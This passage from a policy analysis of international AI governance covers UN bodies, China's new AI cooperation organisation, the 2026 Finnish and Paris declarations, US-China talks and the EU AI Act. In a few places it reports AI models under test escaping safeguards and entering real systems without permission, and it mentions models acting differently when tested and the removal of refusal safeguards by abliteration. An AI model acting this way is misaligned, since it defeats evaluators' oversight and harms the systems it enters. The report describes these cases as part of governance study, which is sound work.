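UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, acted first, in November 2021, when its members, then numbering 193, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Like the OECD's text, it is not legally binding, but it is blunter in places. It says that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to it. China accepted these provisions along with every other member, which suggests that governments thought they were giving up little. UNESCO asks members to report on what they have done, but it cannot penalise those that ignore the text. It also helps governments assess whether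 their laws and institutions are ready for AI. That help may be the Recommendation's main practical effect, since it reaches countries that the OECD's work has largely missed.

No member opposed the Recommendation, but the United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, so it had no say. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

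Every member of the UN General Assembly has one vote. The Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI in March 2024, without a vote, from an American draft with more than 120 co-sponsors. The resolution calls on governments and others not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese draft on helping developing countries build their AI capabilities, also without a vote and with American support. That resolution also supports a "non-discriminatory business environment", which an exporter could quote against a country that shuts out its AI.

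The two resolutions are not binding, but they are good evidence that the United States and China can agree on general principles, because each government backed the other's draft.

### The Scientific Panel and the Geneva Dialogue

The UN General Assembly can't normally impose duties on states, but it can create UN bodies and appoint people to them. In September 2024 it decided to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. It settled the terms of both on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

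The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and publish a yearly report that must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. For example, the Panel could describe how models under test had entered real companies' systems and judge how likely that is to happen again, but it could not tell a government to license such tests. It has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records, and military AI is outside its remit.

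The main objection came in February 2026, when the Assembly voted on the Panel's members. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had chosen 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The American delegate argued that the Panel went beyond the UN's mandate and competence.

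A scientific report can influence rules even if the group that writes it isn't allowed to recommend anything, though that restriction does make the charge seem strong. The UN's climate panel works under a similar restriction, and its reports have set the terms of climate negotiations for more than thirty years. A government that wants no global rules on AI has some reason to resist an agreed account of the risks.

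The Panel's reports go to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. It brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days. Its subjects include safe systems, human oversight, open-source models and the compatibility of national rules. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules. The co-chairs of each session write a summary of the discussion that binds nobody, so governments have no need to block ideas they dislike. Formal consultations come with the second session, when the co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" on which questions most need international attention.

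### The Security Council

Unlike other UN bodies, the Security Council can order measures that every UN member must carry out if it finds a threat to international peace. It used this power in 2004 to adopt Resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction out of terrorists' hands. In principle, the Council could likewise require states to supervise their frontier AI developers.

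But such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. Most frontier developers are in two of those five countries. A state that had suffered serious harm from an American or Chinese model could bring the matter to the Council, and the developer's government could then stop any binding order. (Proposals for a new oversight institution run into the same two governments, which is why direct talks between Washington and Beijing matter.)

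The Security Council held debates on AI in July 2023, December 2024 and September 2025, but none led to a resolution. It returned to the subject on 23 September 2026. At the 2025 debate, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. As long as the United States holds that view, the Council's power to bind states will not extend to American developers.

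### Who has joined China's organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation on 26 July 2025, and for almost a year no other country formally announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Then, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The Russian government newspaper published the full list in Российская газета's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026):

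| Region | Countries that signed on 16 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia |
| Latin America | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela |

None of the 29 belongs to the G7, the EU or the OECD. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China's Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). That is about a fifth of the UN's membership.

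Many more governments came to the conference that opened in Shanghai the day after the signing. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) puts attendance at 102 countries and international organisations. India, which also wants to speak for developing countries on AI, was not among the 29.

The organisation is still being set up. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the Foreign Ministry said China was the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, as Казаков (2026) reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Chinese officials were still talking then about bringing the organisation into operation.

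### What the organisation is for

Under the agreement, the organisation is an independent intergovernmental body with its headquarters in Shanghai. Its role is to promote international co-operation and global governance, and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

*世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency, lists three priorities for the World AI Cooperation Organisation. The first is to build members' abilities in AI through training, joint research and technical co-operation, so that developing countries share in the benefits. The second is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to encourage them to develop open-source AI together. The third is to support the UN, including its 2024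 agreement on digital co-operation.

Safety gets much less detail. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a body that links the communications authorities of post-Soviet states, includes safe, ethical and trustworthy AI among the organisation's objectives. It also lists harmonising technical standards and making different systems work together among the main functions. Standards could matter a good deal for safety if they covered dangerous capabilities or tests before release, but they could equally be limited to data formats and connections between products.

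孙 and 周 note that the agreement has provisions on the organisation's structure, decision-making and membership, but neither their report nor the Foreign Ministry's announcement names the organs or explains how they vote. Members are to respect each other's sovereign equality and settle matters by consultation, which would suit consensus or one vote each better than votes weighted by size. If 38 members decide by consensus, China or any other member could block a safety standard it dislikes. If they decide by simple majority, 20 of them could adopt the standard over China's objection, though China could presumably still decline to apply it.

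China has told prospective members not to expect demanding rules. According to 孙 and 周, membership will bring no "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development and will leave members free to work with anyone else. These assurances make it easy to join, but they also make the organisation unlikely to require anything burdensome of a member with frontier developers, which for now chiefly means China.

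### Access, control and rights

When the Assembly set up the Panel and the Dialogue, Iraq spoke for the G77 and China, the main group of developing countries at the UN. Iraq argued that AI could transform public services, health and education, but only if countries had fair access to it, and that developing countries must take a full part in shaping the rules. It named sovereignty among the principles to follow. Another Xinhua report, *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制* (潘, 2025), covers the speech.

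China makes a similar case for its organisation. Its premier, Li Qiang, warned in 2025 that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published the same day, calls AI an "international public good".

China gains from this argument because countries that learn to use AI with Chinese help may later buy Chinese products. Russia has openly stated the same motive. Российская газета quotes Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who expects membership to help promote Russian AI in foreign markets.

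The countries asking for access have good reasons. A rural clinic with one doctor may gain more from a diagnostic model than a well-staffed city hospital. A ministry that relies on a foreign hosted service can lose it if the provider raises its price, leaves the country or has to comply with its own government's sanctions. Models also tend to work worse in languages with little written material online, and their makers have little commercial reason to fix this. Slower, more careful development of frontier AI therefore has real drawbacks for these countries, which countries that already have the technology can easily overlook when they write an agreement.

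Access can improve safety too. A regulator needs skilled staff and computing power to test an imported model. Many of the middle powers that Schwab and colleagues studied have no body that evaluates AI, and most of them are richer than the typical signatory in Shanghai. Training and joint research might give other governments some means of checking the AI they import, including from China.

The open-source part of the plan is harder to reconcile with safety. Open-weight models make a poor country less dependent on foreign companies, though nobody can withdraw a dangerous one once it has been released. A government may reasonably accept that risk for its own people, but its neighbours also bear some of it.

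Sovereignty can also help or hinder efforts to control unsafe AI. A country can invoke it to set its own conditions for foreign AI or block a service altogether, but a country with frontier developers can also use it to refuse inspectors. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and India, addresses both sovereignty and co-operation in a joint statement. In the version published by Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, members respect national sovereignty while strengthening co-ordination on governance rules and technical standards, but the statement doesn't settle what happens when the two conflict.

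The American government has argued mainly against central control. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for surveillance technology. The objection has some merit, because governments with poor records on surveillance have the same vote in the General Assembly as any other, and an organisation of 193 members would be slow to regulate a technology that changes by the month. It is weaker against the bodies that the UN has created, because none of them can control a developer. The plan also proposed exporting complete packages of American chips, models and applications to allies and partners, so the United States and China are competing to supply the countries that want AI.

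European governments put more weight on rights and safety, and have written them into binding law through the AI Act. They have been accommodating at the UN. Denmark, speaking for the EU in August 2025, welcomed the Panel and the Dialogue as ways to share knowledge and build abilities, especially in developing countries, according to 潘. This wording is close to the G77's. The EU probably risked little by supporting them, because nothing the Dialogue produces can weaken the AI Act.

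### Whether two bodies help or hinder common principles

*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in China's state-run Economic Daily (经济日报), presents the new organisation as a response to governance that is fragmented and leaves developing countries badly under-represented. The organisation does help with representation, but its effect on fragmentation is less obvious, since it adds another institution to the many that already exist.

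The two bodies hardly compete on principles. The Shanghai agreement's stated aims would fit easily in the UNESCO or OECD text, and Guterres attended the signing. Several members of China's organisation also belong to the other camp's arrangements. Brazil adheres to the OECD Recommendation, Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024, and Kenya was a founding member of a network of government AI safety institutes that included the United States and Britain. These countries could carry ideas between the groups. Officials who gain experience in Shanghai may also be better prepared for the UN consultations in 2027.

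If the World AI Cooperation Organisation writes its own rules, developers and regulators could face duplicate testing. Suppose its members agree on one test for whether a model can help people write malicious software, and European standards bodies agree on another. A developer that sells in both Nairobi and Paris would have to pass both, and a Kenyan regulator might be unable to rely on a European result. The organisation could instead adopt existing international standards, since China takes part in the main international standards bodies. This would spread the standards to countries that have had little part in writing them.

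A larger problem is that the new organisation makes it harder to trade access to AI for safety commitments. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Countries that want AI might accept safety duties on similar terms, but the exchange works only if the suppliers insist on it together. China now offers access with few constraints and the United States competes with its own products, so an importing country can get AI without accepting any safety duty. Having two bodies with different members therefore probably makes it a little easier to agree on common wording but harder to agree on common rules, at least while their most powerful members are rivals.

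### What a harmed country could do

Suppose criminals use a Chinese open-weight model to defraud thousands of bank customers in Kenya. The Kenyan government could raise the case at the Global Dialogue, and the Scientific Panel could cover this kind of fraud in its next report, but neither body could order the developer to publish a fix. Through the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, Kenya would at least have a standing channel to the Chinese government, which it lacks at the OECD or the Council of Europe. Kenya could ask for technical help there, or propose a standard for testing such models before release. But the organisation's announced functions do not include receiving incident reports, compensating victims or making members restrain their companies.

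If the model were American, the Shanghai organisation could offer Kenya only advice and training, because the United States is not a member. The UN includes both governments, but the United States could veto any binding measure there. In either case, Kenya would have to rely mainly on its own law and banks, and on whatever the developer chose to do.

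## The 2026 declarations on frontier AI and the talks between the United States and China

In the autumn of 2026, countries that import most of their frontier AI tried twice to agree on what its developers should do. During the same months, the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier AI, held their own talks.

The declarations grew out of a series of summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a statement accepting that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreeing to study the risks together. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or release a model that they could not keep within those limits. Several governments at Seoul agreed to link their national testing institutes, and ten members, including the United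 States but not China, launched a network that November. Later summits paid more attention to economic benefits. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement in Paris in February 2025. The United States and China endorsed the one in New Delhi a year later, which was voluntary and mostly about spreading AI's benefits. The testing network has also dropped "safety" from its name, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

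### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The intrusions by models under test in the summer of 2026 turned governments' attention back to safety. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a short appeal, published in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders who signed it mention AI systems that recently got around test safeguards and entered real systems without permission. They also want to manage these risks without widening the gap in AI access between countries, which was a main concern of the countries that joined China's organisation. Three of those countries (Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa) also signed the Call.

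Published counts of the signatories differ. The Finnish list has 22 names, but one is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission, and two are from Finland, whose president and prime minister both signed. That leaves 20 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries and the Commission, based on a list that the Dutch government released a day later. Either that figure counts Finland twice or another country had joined by then, since the Call remains open to new signatures. Anyone who reports 22 countries has probably counted every name as a country.

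Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU, and the others include Canada, Australia, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September.

The leaders first ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Asking companies for mandatory testing is odd because only a government can require it of every company, and the leaders do not promise to pass laws that would do so. To prevent intrusions like the summer's, a government would also need rules on how companies isolate and monitor models during testing.

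The leaders also want qualified evaluators to have "sufficient access", which largely determines how much they can learn. An evaluator who can only question a finished chatbot may see it refuse to help with a cyberattack, but cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or its safeguards are working. To find out, the evaluator needs a version without the safeguards. If the model might behave differently when it detects a test, the evaluator may also need to see its internal reasoning or its parameters. Companies have commercial and security reasons to guard all of these, and the leaders do not say who decides when access is sufficient.

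Governments and regional organisations are supposed to co-ordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. The Commission could start fairly soon, because the AI Act already requires some developers to report such incidents to it. It would have to protect the trade secrets and security details in those reports. Most of the other signatories would first need a law requiring developers to report incidents to them. The leaders also ask governments to ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. This may be the most valuable request for a country like Moldova, which is unlikely to build its own testing institute.

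The leaders' most ambitious request is that UN members "explore" creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Setting standards would be the easiest part, because many bodies already do it. Verification means checking that developers or governments keep their promises, so inspectors would need access to companies in the United States and China, and both governments would have to agree to this.

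Convening states when AI reaches a capability threshold is a newer idea, and it needs more preparation than it seems to. Suppose governments agree to meet when a model can break into a well-defended hospital network without human help. They would have to choose a standard network to test on, decide how often the model must succeed, and arrange for someone to report the result. They have little national practice to copy, since none of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues studied sets a capability threshold. The leaders also don't say what the meeting could decide. Still, governments would be able to meet sooner in an emergency if they had already agreed on what would trigger a meeting.

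### The Paris Call

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The French presidency, the Élysée, published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch list of signatories has nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia).

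Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies instead. That count leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and includes the Japanese company Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list. The Dutch list is more reliable because it comes from a government that signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

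Only five countries signed both declarations. Fifteen of the September signatories, including Germany, are missing from the Paris list, as is the European Commission. Governments may have had practical reasons for this, such as short notice, but their absence means the companies made their promises to a rather small group.

The promises themselves vary in strength. Some signatories commit to do something, while elsewhere they only recognise that it would be useful:

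| Who | Firm commitments | Weaker wording |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | Build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Recognise the role of existing testing networks; recognise the value of better incident reporting, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help |
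| Governments | Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Recognise the need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; support independent evaluation where appropriate; be able to shut down models within their control | Acknowledge the risk that people remove safeguards; recognise the importance of continuous monitoring and protected internal reporting |

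The commitment on shutting down models may be the most useful one. It applies during training and internal use as well as after release, so it covers the stage when the summer's intrusions occurred. For open-weight models that others have already downloaded, the developers only acknowledge the danger of techniques such as abliteration, in which a user finds and removes the internal activity associated with refusing a request. Several signatory companies publish open-weight models or host them for others, so a firmer promise would have been against their interests.

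The commitment on independent evaluation is weaker than the mandatory tests that leaders had asked for in September. In Paris, developers agreed to support outside evaluation only where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and consistent with their existing practices. A company that gives outsiders little access today could therefore argue that it is already keeping its promise. The commitment to follow safety standards also has a gap, because the signatories do not say which country's standards apply when a developer trains a model in one country and sells it in many others.

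The signatories say they are committed to incident reporting and early warning, but in the detailed passage they only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". If a Canadian company's model carried out an intrusion, Norway couldn't point to a sentence that entitles it to a report.

The passage on harm that crosses borders addresses the problem of spillover more directly than anything in the OECD principles. Suppose a Canadian company's model shuts down a hospital in Norway. The hospital would need to know which country's court could hear its claim, which country's law applied, and whether it had to prove that the company was careless. It would also need a way to collect any damages in Canada. States have answered similar questions in the international conventions on nuclear accidents. Under those conventions, the operator of the plant is liable without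 proof of fault, and the courts of the country where the accident happened usually hear the claims. They also let countries cap what the operator pays.

The governments in Paris went no further than recognising a need for clearer laws, partly to protect the people affected and partly to give AI companies "legal certainty". These aims can conflict. A low cap on damages would give a company much more certainty but leave many victims without full compensation.

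CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call lacks teeth, Stanciuc reported. That seems right about enforcement, since the signatories set no deadlines, created no body to check on them and agreed no penalties. They also set no shared limits on risk. In this respect Paris was weaker than Seoul, where each company at least promised to set its own limit. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI made that promise in Seoul, but none is on the list of Paris signatories.

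Macron was more positive on the day, saying that he had obtained commitments from everyone on independent evaluation, sharing alerts and making developers responsible. The Paris Call has an advantage over the September one because companies signed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are more closely bound by their own public promise than by a request from Iceland's prime minister. LawZero, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation, which worries about the same dangers as CeSIA, also supported the Call.

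### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments announced further channels for consultation. Stanford University's DigiChina project asked specialists about the visit for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, and they were unsure how promising those channels were.

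Xi spent three days in Washington in September, and on the 26th both governments announced that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting planned for November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the Chinese statement as a single page with few details. The summit produced no major breakthrough, though analysts thought regular contact between officials could make relations more stable.

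The two governments use different names for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. China Economic Net's commentary on the agreement, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence throughout. The difference hardly matters if "super intelligence" is just another name for AI. But researchers usually reserve the word for systems far more capable than any human, and an official who read it that way could decide that an ordinary AI-assisted cyberattack is not an "SI incident".

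Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear which incidents are serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. Some people compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The comparison helps show what the channel could do and what it needs.

If an American company's model broke into a Chinese power company during a test, investigators in China would trace the intrusion to computers in the United States and might well take it for an attack by the American government. A quick message might prevent retaliation by explaining the mistake, identifying the machines involved and confirming that the company had stopped the model.

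But the American government can only pass on what it knows, so a channel between governments will work poorly if companies have no duty to tell their own government about incidents, as in OpenAI's wiki incident. China would also have to believe the message. Both governments have reason to suspect that the other might describe a deliberate attack as an accident, so officials would probably need to share technical evidence they would rather keep secret.

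China wanted the dialogue to cover misuse as well as accidents. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Trump was more reserved, saying in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

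On 10 November, a day after the Paris meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command of the technology. A thorough exchange could benefit every importing country, because most frontier models would then come from companies whose governments knew how to test them. But learning better tests would not commit either government to making developers use them. After the Shenzhen summit, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article for the Chinese business publication Caixin, that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

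### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It also reports Trump as saying that they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition. BigGo Finance is a financial news site, and its report is weak evidence for such a large claim. The official Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), describes an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries, a much broader subject than AI.

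The best-documented result concerns military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The report also mentions "other safeguards" without listing them. These may be the minimum guardrails, which would then have little to do with how companies develop or release civilian models.

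Even on military AI, Bessent described the agreement in two different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a general ordered an attack and a drone then chose its own targets, the attack would fit the second description but not the first, because no human was involved in choosing the targets. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Each would also find it hard to check the other, since an observer who sees a missile land can't tell who or what chose the target.

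On the day of the meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's call does not show that China was ready to accept inspectors, because a general appeal for human control commits a government to very little.

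The two countries also kept competing. Earlier that week, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips and signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. A spokeswoman for China's Foreign Ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" groups in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. That belief limits what the dialogue can do, because a government that sees its lead as a safety measure will be slow to accept any rule that might reduce it, even one that would make its own models safer.

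### Britain's plan for the G20

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to bring the United States and China into a wider agreement. Stanciuc reported in September that Burnham intended to broker one, and on 30 November Burnham named it the "Manchester Compact". Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek the compact, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

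The G20 is a sensible place to try. The United States, China, India, Japan and the EU all belong to it, so Britain would not have to create a new group or choose between existing ones. The drawback is that the G20 works by consensus, so any member, including either of the two main AI producers, could remove any sentence it disliked.

Human oversight should be the easiest of the four subjects to agree on, because Trump and Xi have already accepted a version of it for military AI. Disclosure of incidents could build on their new channel. Independent checks will probably be the hardest, since they would give outsiders a right to examine American and Chinese companies. A likely outcome is a text in which the G20's members commit to human control but only recognise the value of outside evaluation.

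Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order could spare companies from having to adapt twice, since a British law passed first might conflict with whatever the G20 later agreed. But Britain could lose a year or more waiting for an agreement that other governments can weaken or block, and it would have more to offer in the negotiations if it could show that its own rules worked.

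### Agreement without the main producers

An agreement among importing countries can only slightly reduce the danger at its source. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the United States and China each have a 4% chance per year of an AI accident that harms everybody, and that twenty other countries have a 0.05% chance each. If the accidents are independent, the total risk is about 8.8% a year. If the twenty countries agree on rules that halve their own risk, the total falls to about 8.3%. If they instead leave their own risk unchanged but persuade developers in the United States and China to cut theirs from 4% to 3.5%, it falls to about 7.8%.

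The second approach does about twice as much good, even though each producer improves by only an eighth. So for the countries that signed the September Call, influence over foreign developers is worth more than perfect supervision of their own. The real figures could be very different, but the result holds as long as most of the risk comes from the two producers.

The Paris Call offers one way to gain that influence, because companies can make promises that their government won't. OpenAI, for example, does not need Trump's permission to disclose a model's known risks to Norway. But such promises last only as long as the company wants to keep them, and competitors that made none may gain an advantage. Breaking a promise might have some legal consequences in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A false public claim about safety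 could qualify. But an American agency would have to bring the case, and the promises in Paris are vague enough for a company to argue that it kept them.

Importing countries can also take some useful steps without the producers' help. They can pool reports of fraud and cyberattacks, so that banks in Finland know by April about a method criminals used in Kenya in March. They can share the cost of testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. They can also agree on which courts should hear claims about cross-border harm, and agree to enforce each other's judgments. This last step could affect American developers too, since the largest have customers, offices and bank accounts in many of these countries. These measures would help most with harm from models already in circulation and least with an accident inside a laboratory in California or Hangzhou.

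Supporters of the declarations might hope that a standard will slowly spread until even countries outside the agreement find it awkward to ignore. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines gives some reason for this hope, because the legal trade in such mines almost stopped even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. However, Russia has used mines on a large scale in Ukraine, and several European members, including Finland, decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because they felt threatened. Governments may be even less willing to keep to a voluntary limit on AI if they believe that a rival is gaining from it.

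Declarations may make governments feel they have done more than they have. Twenty countries asked for mandatory testing in September, and several of them signed a weaker version in Paris in the following weeks. A government could show it was serious by writing the testing requirement into its own law and applying it to every model on sale, including American and Chinese ones. No signatory committed to this in either declaration or said what it would do if a developer refused to be tested.

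## The EU AI Act as a condition for entering a market

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a binding law that sets conditions foreign companies must meet to sell AI in any of the 27 member states. Some of its duties took effect in 2025 and 2026, but the EU has postponed those that most resemble a border check until December 2027 or later.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, introduced the postponement. Technical standards and national authorities were both behind schedule, which lawmakers said had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

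### How the Act reaches foreign companies

The Act applies to any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Placing on the market means supplying the system or model in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not customers pay. The Act can therefore cover a free chatbot from a California company.

The Act can also cover a foreign company that sells nothing in the EU, if people there use what its AI system produces. Suppose a recruitment agency in Singapore runs applications through an AI tool on its own computers and emails a shortlist to a bank in Frankfurt. Because the bank uses the shortlist in the EU, both the agency and the toolmaker may have duties under the Act, even though the tool itself never enters the EU. The reach of this rule is uncertain because the scope clause, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's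 *Article 2*, covers output that "is used" in the EU, while a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) refers to output intended for use there. If intent is required, a toolmaker that knew nothing about the Frankfurt bank would probably have no duties.

A company's duties depend on whether it supplies an AI system or a general-purpose model. An AI system is a finished tool that people use, such as one for hiring. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on the Act's list, which includes hiring, credit scoring and policing, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. A general-purpose model can underlie many systems, so its developer's duties depend mainly on how capable the model is.

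Under the Act, importers and distributors have duties only for AI systems. The definitions of both roles in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, do not mention models. Importers therefore do not have to check a general-purpose model's documents before the model enters the EU, even if it is a frontier model.

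### Which duties apply now

| Applies from | Duty | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation and unfair social scoring | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | €15 million or 3% |
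| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | €35 million or 7% |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, including importers' checks | €15 million or 3% |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | €15 million or 3% |

The percentages refer to worldwide annual turnover, and the maximum fine is normally the higher of the two figures. A model provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

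As the table shows, the EU can now enforce rules on the most advanced models, which other governments have mostly left to voluntary commitments, but it cannot yet apply the Act's main requirements to a simple program that sorts job applications.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. Most providers must also document how they trained and tested the model, and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its limits. A provider from outside the EU must normally appoint an authorised representative before it releases the model there. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and responds to requests from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must resign and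 tell the AI Office why.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also test their models, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

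A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the systemic-risk criteria, but it does not need to wait for approval before releasing the model.

### A hiring tool from Canada

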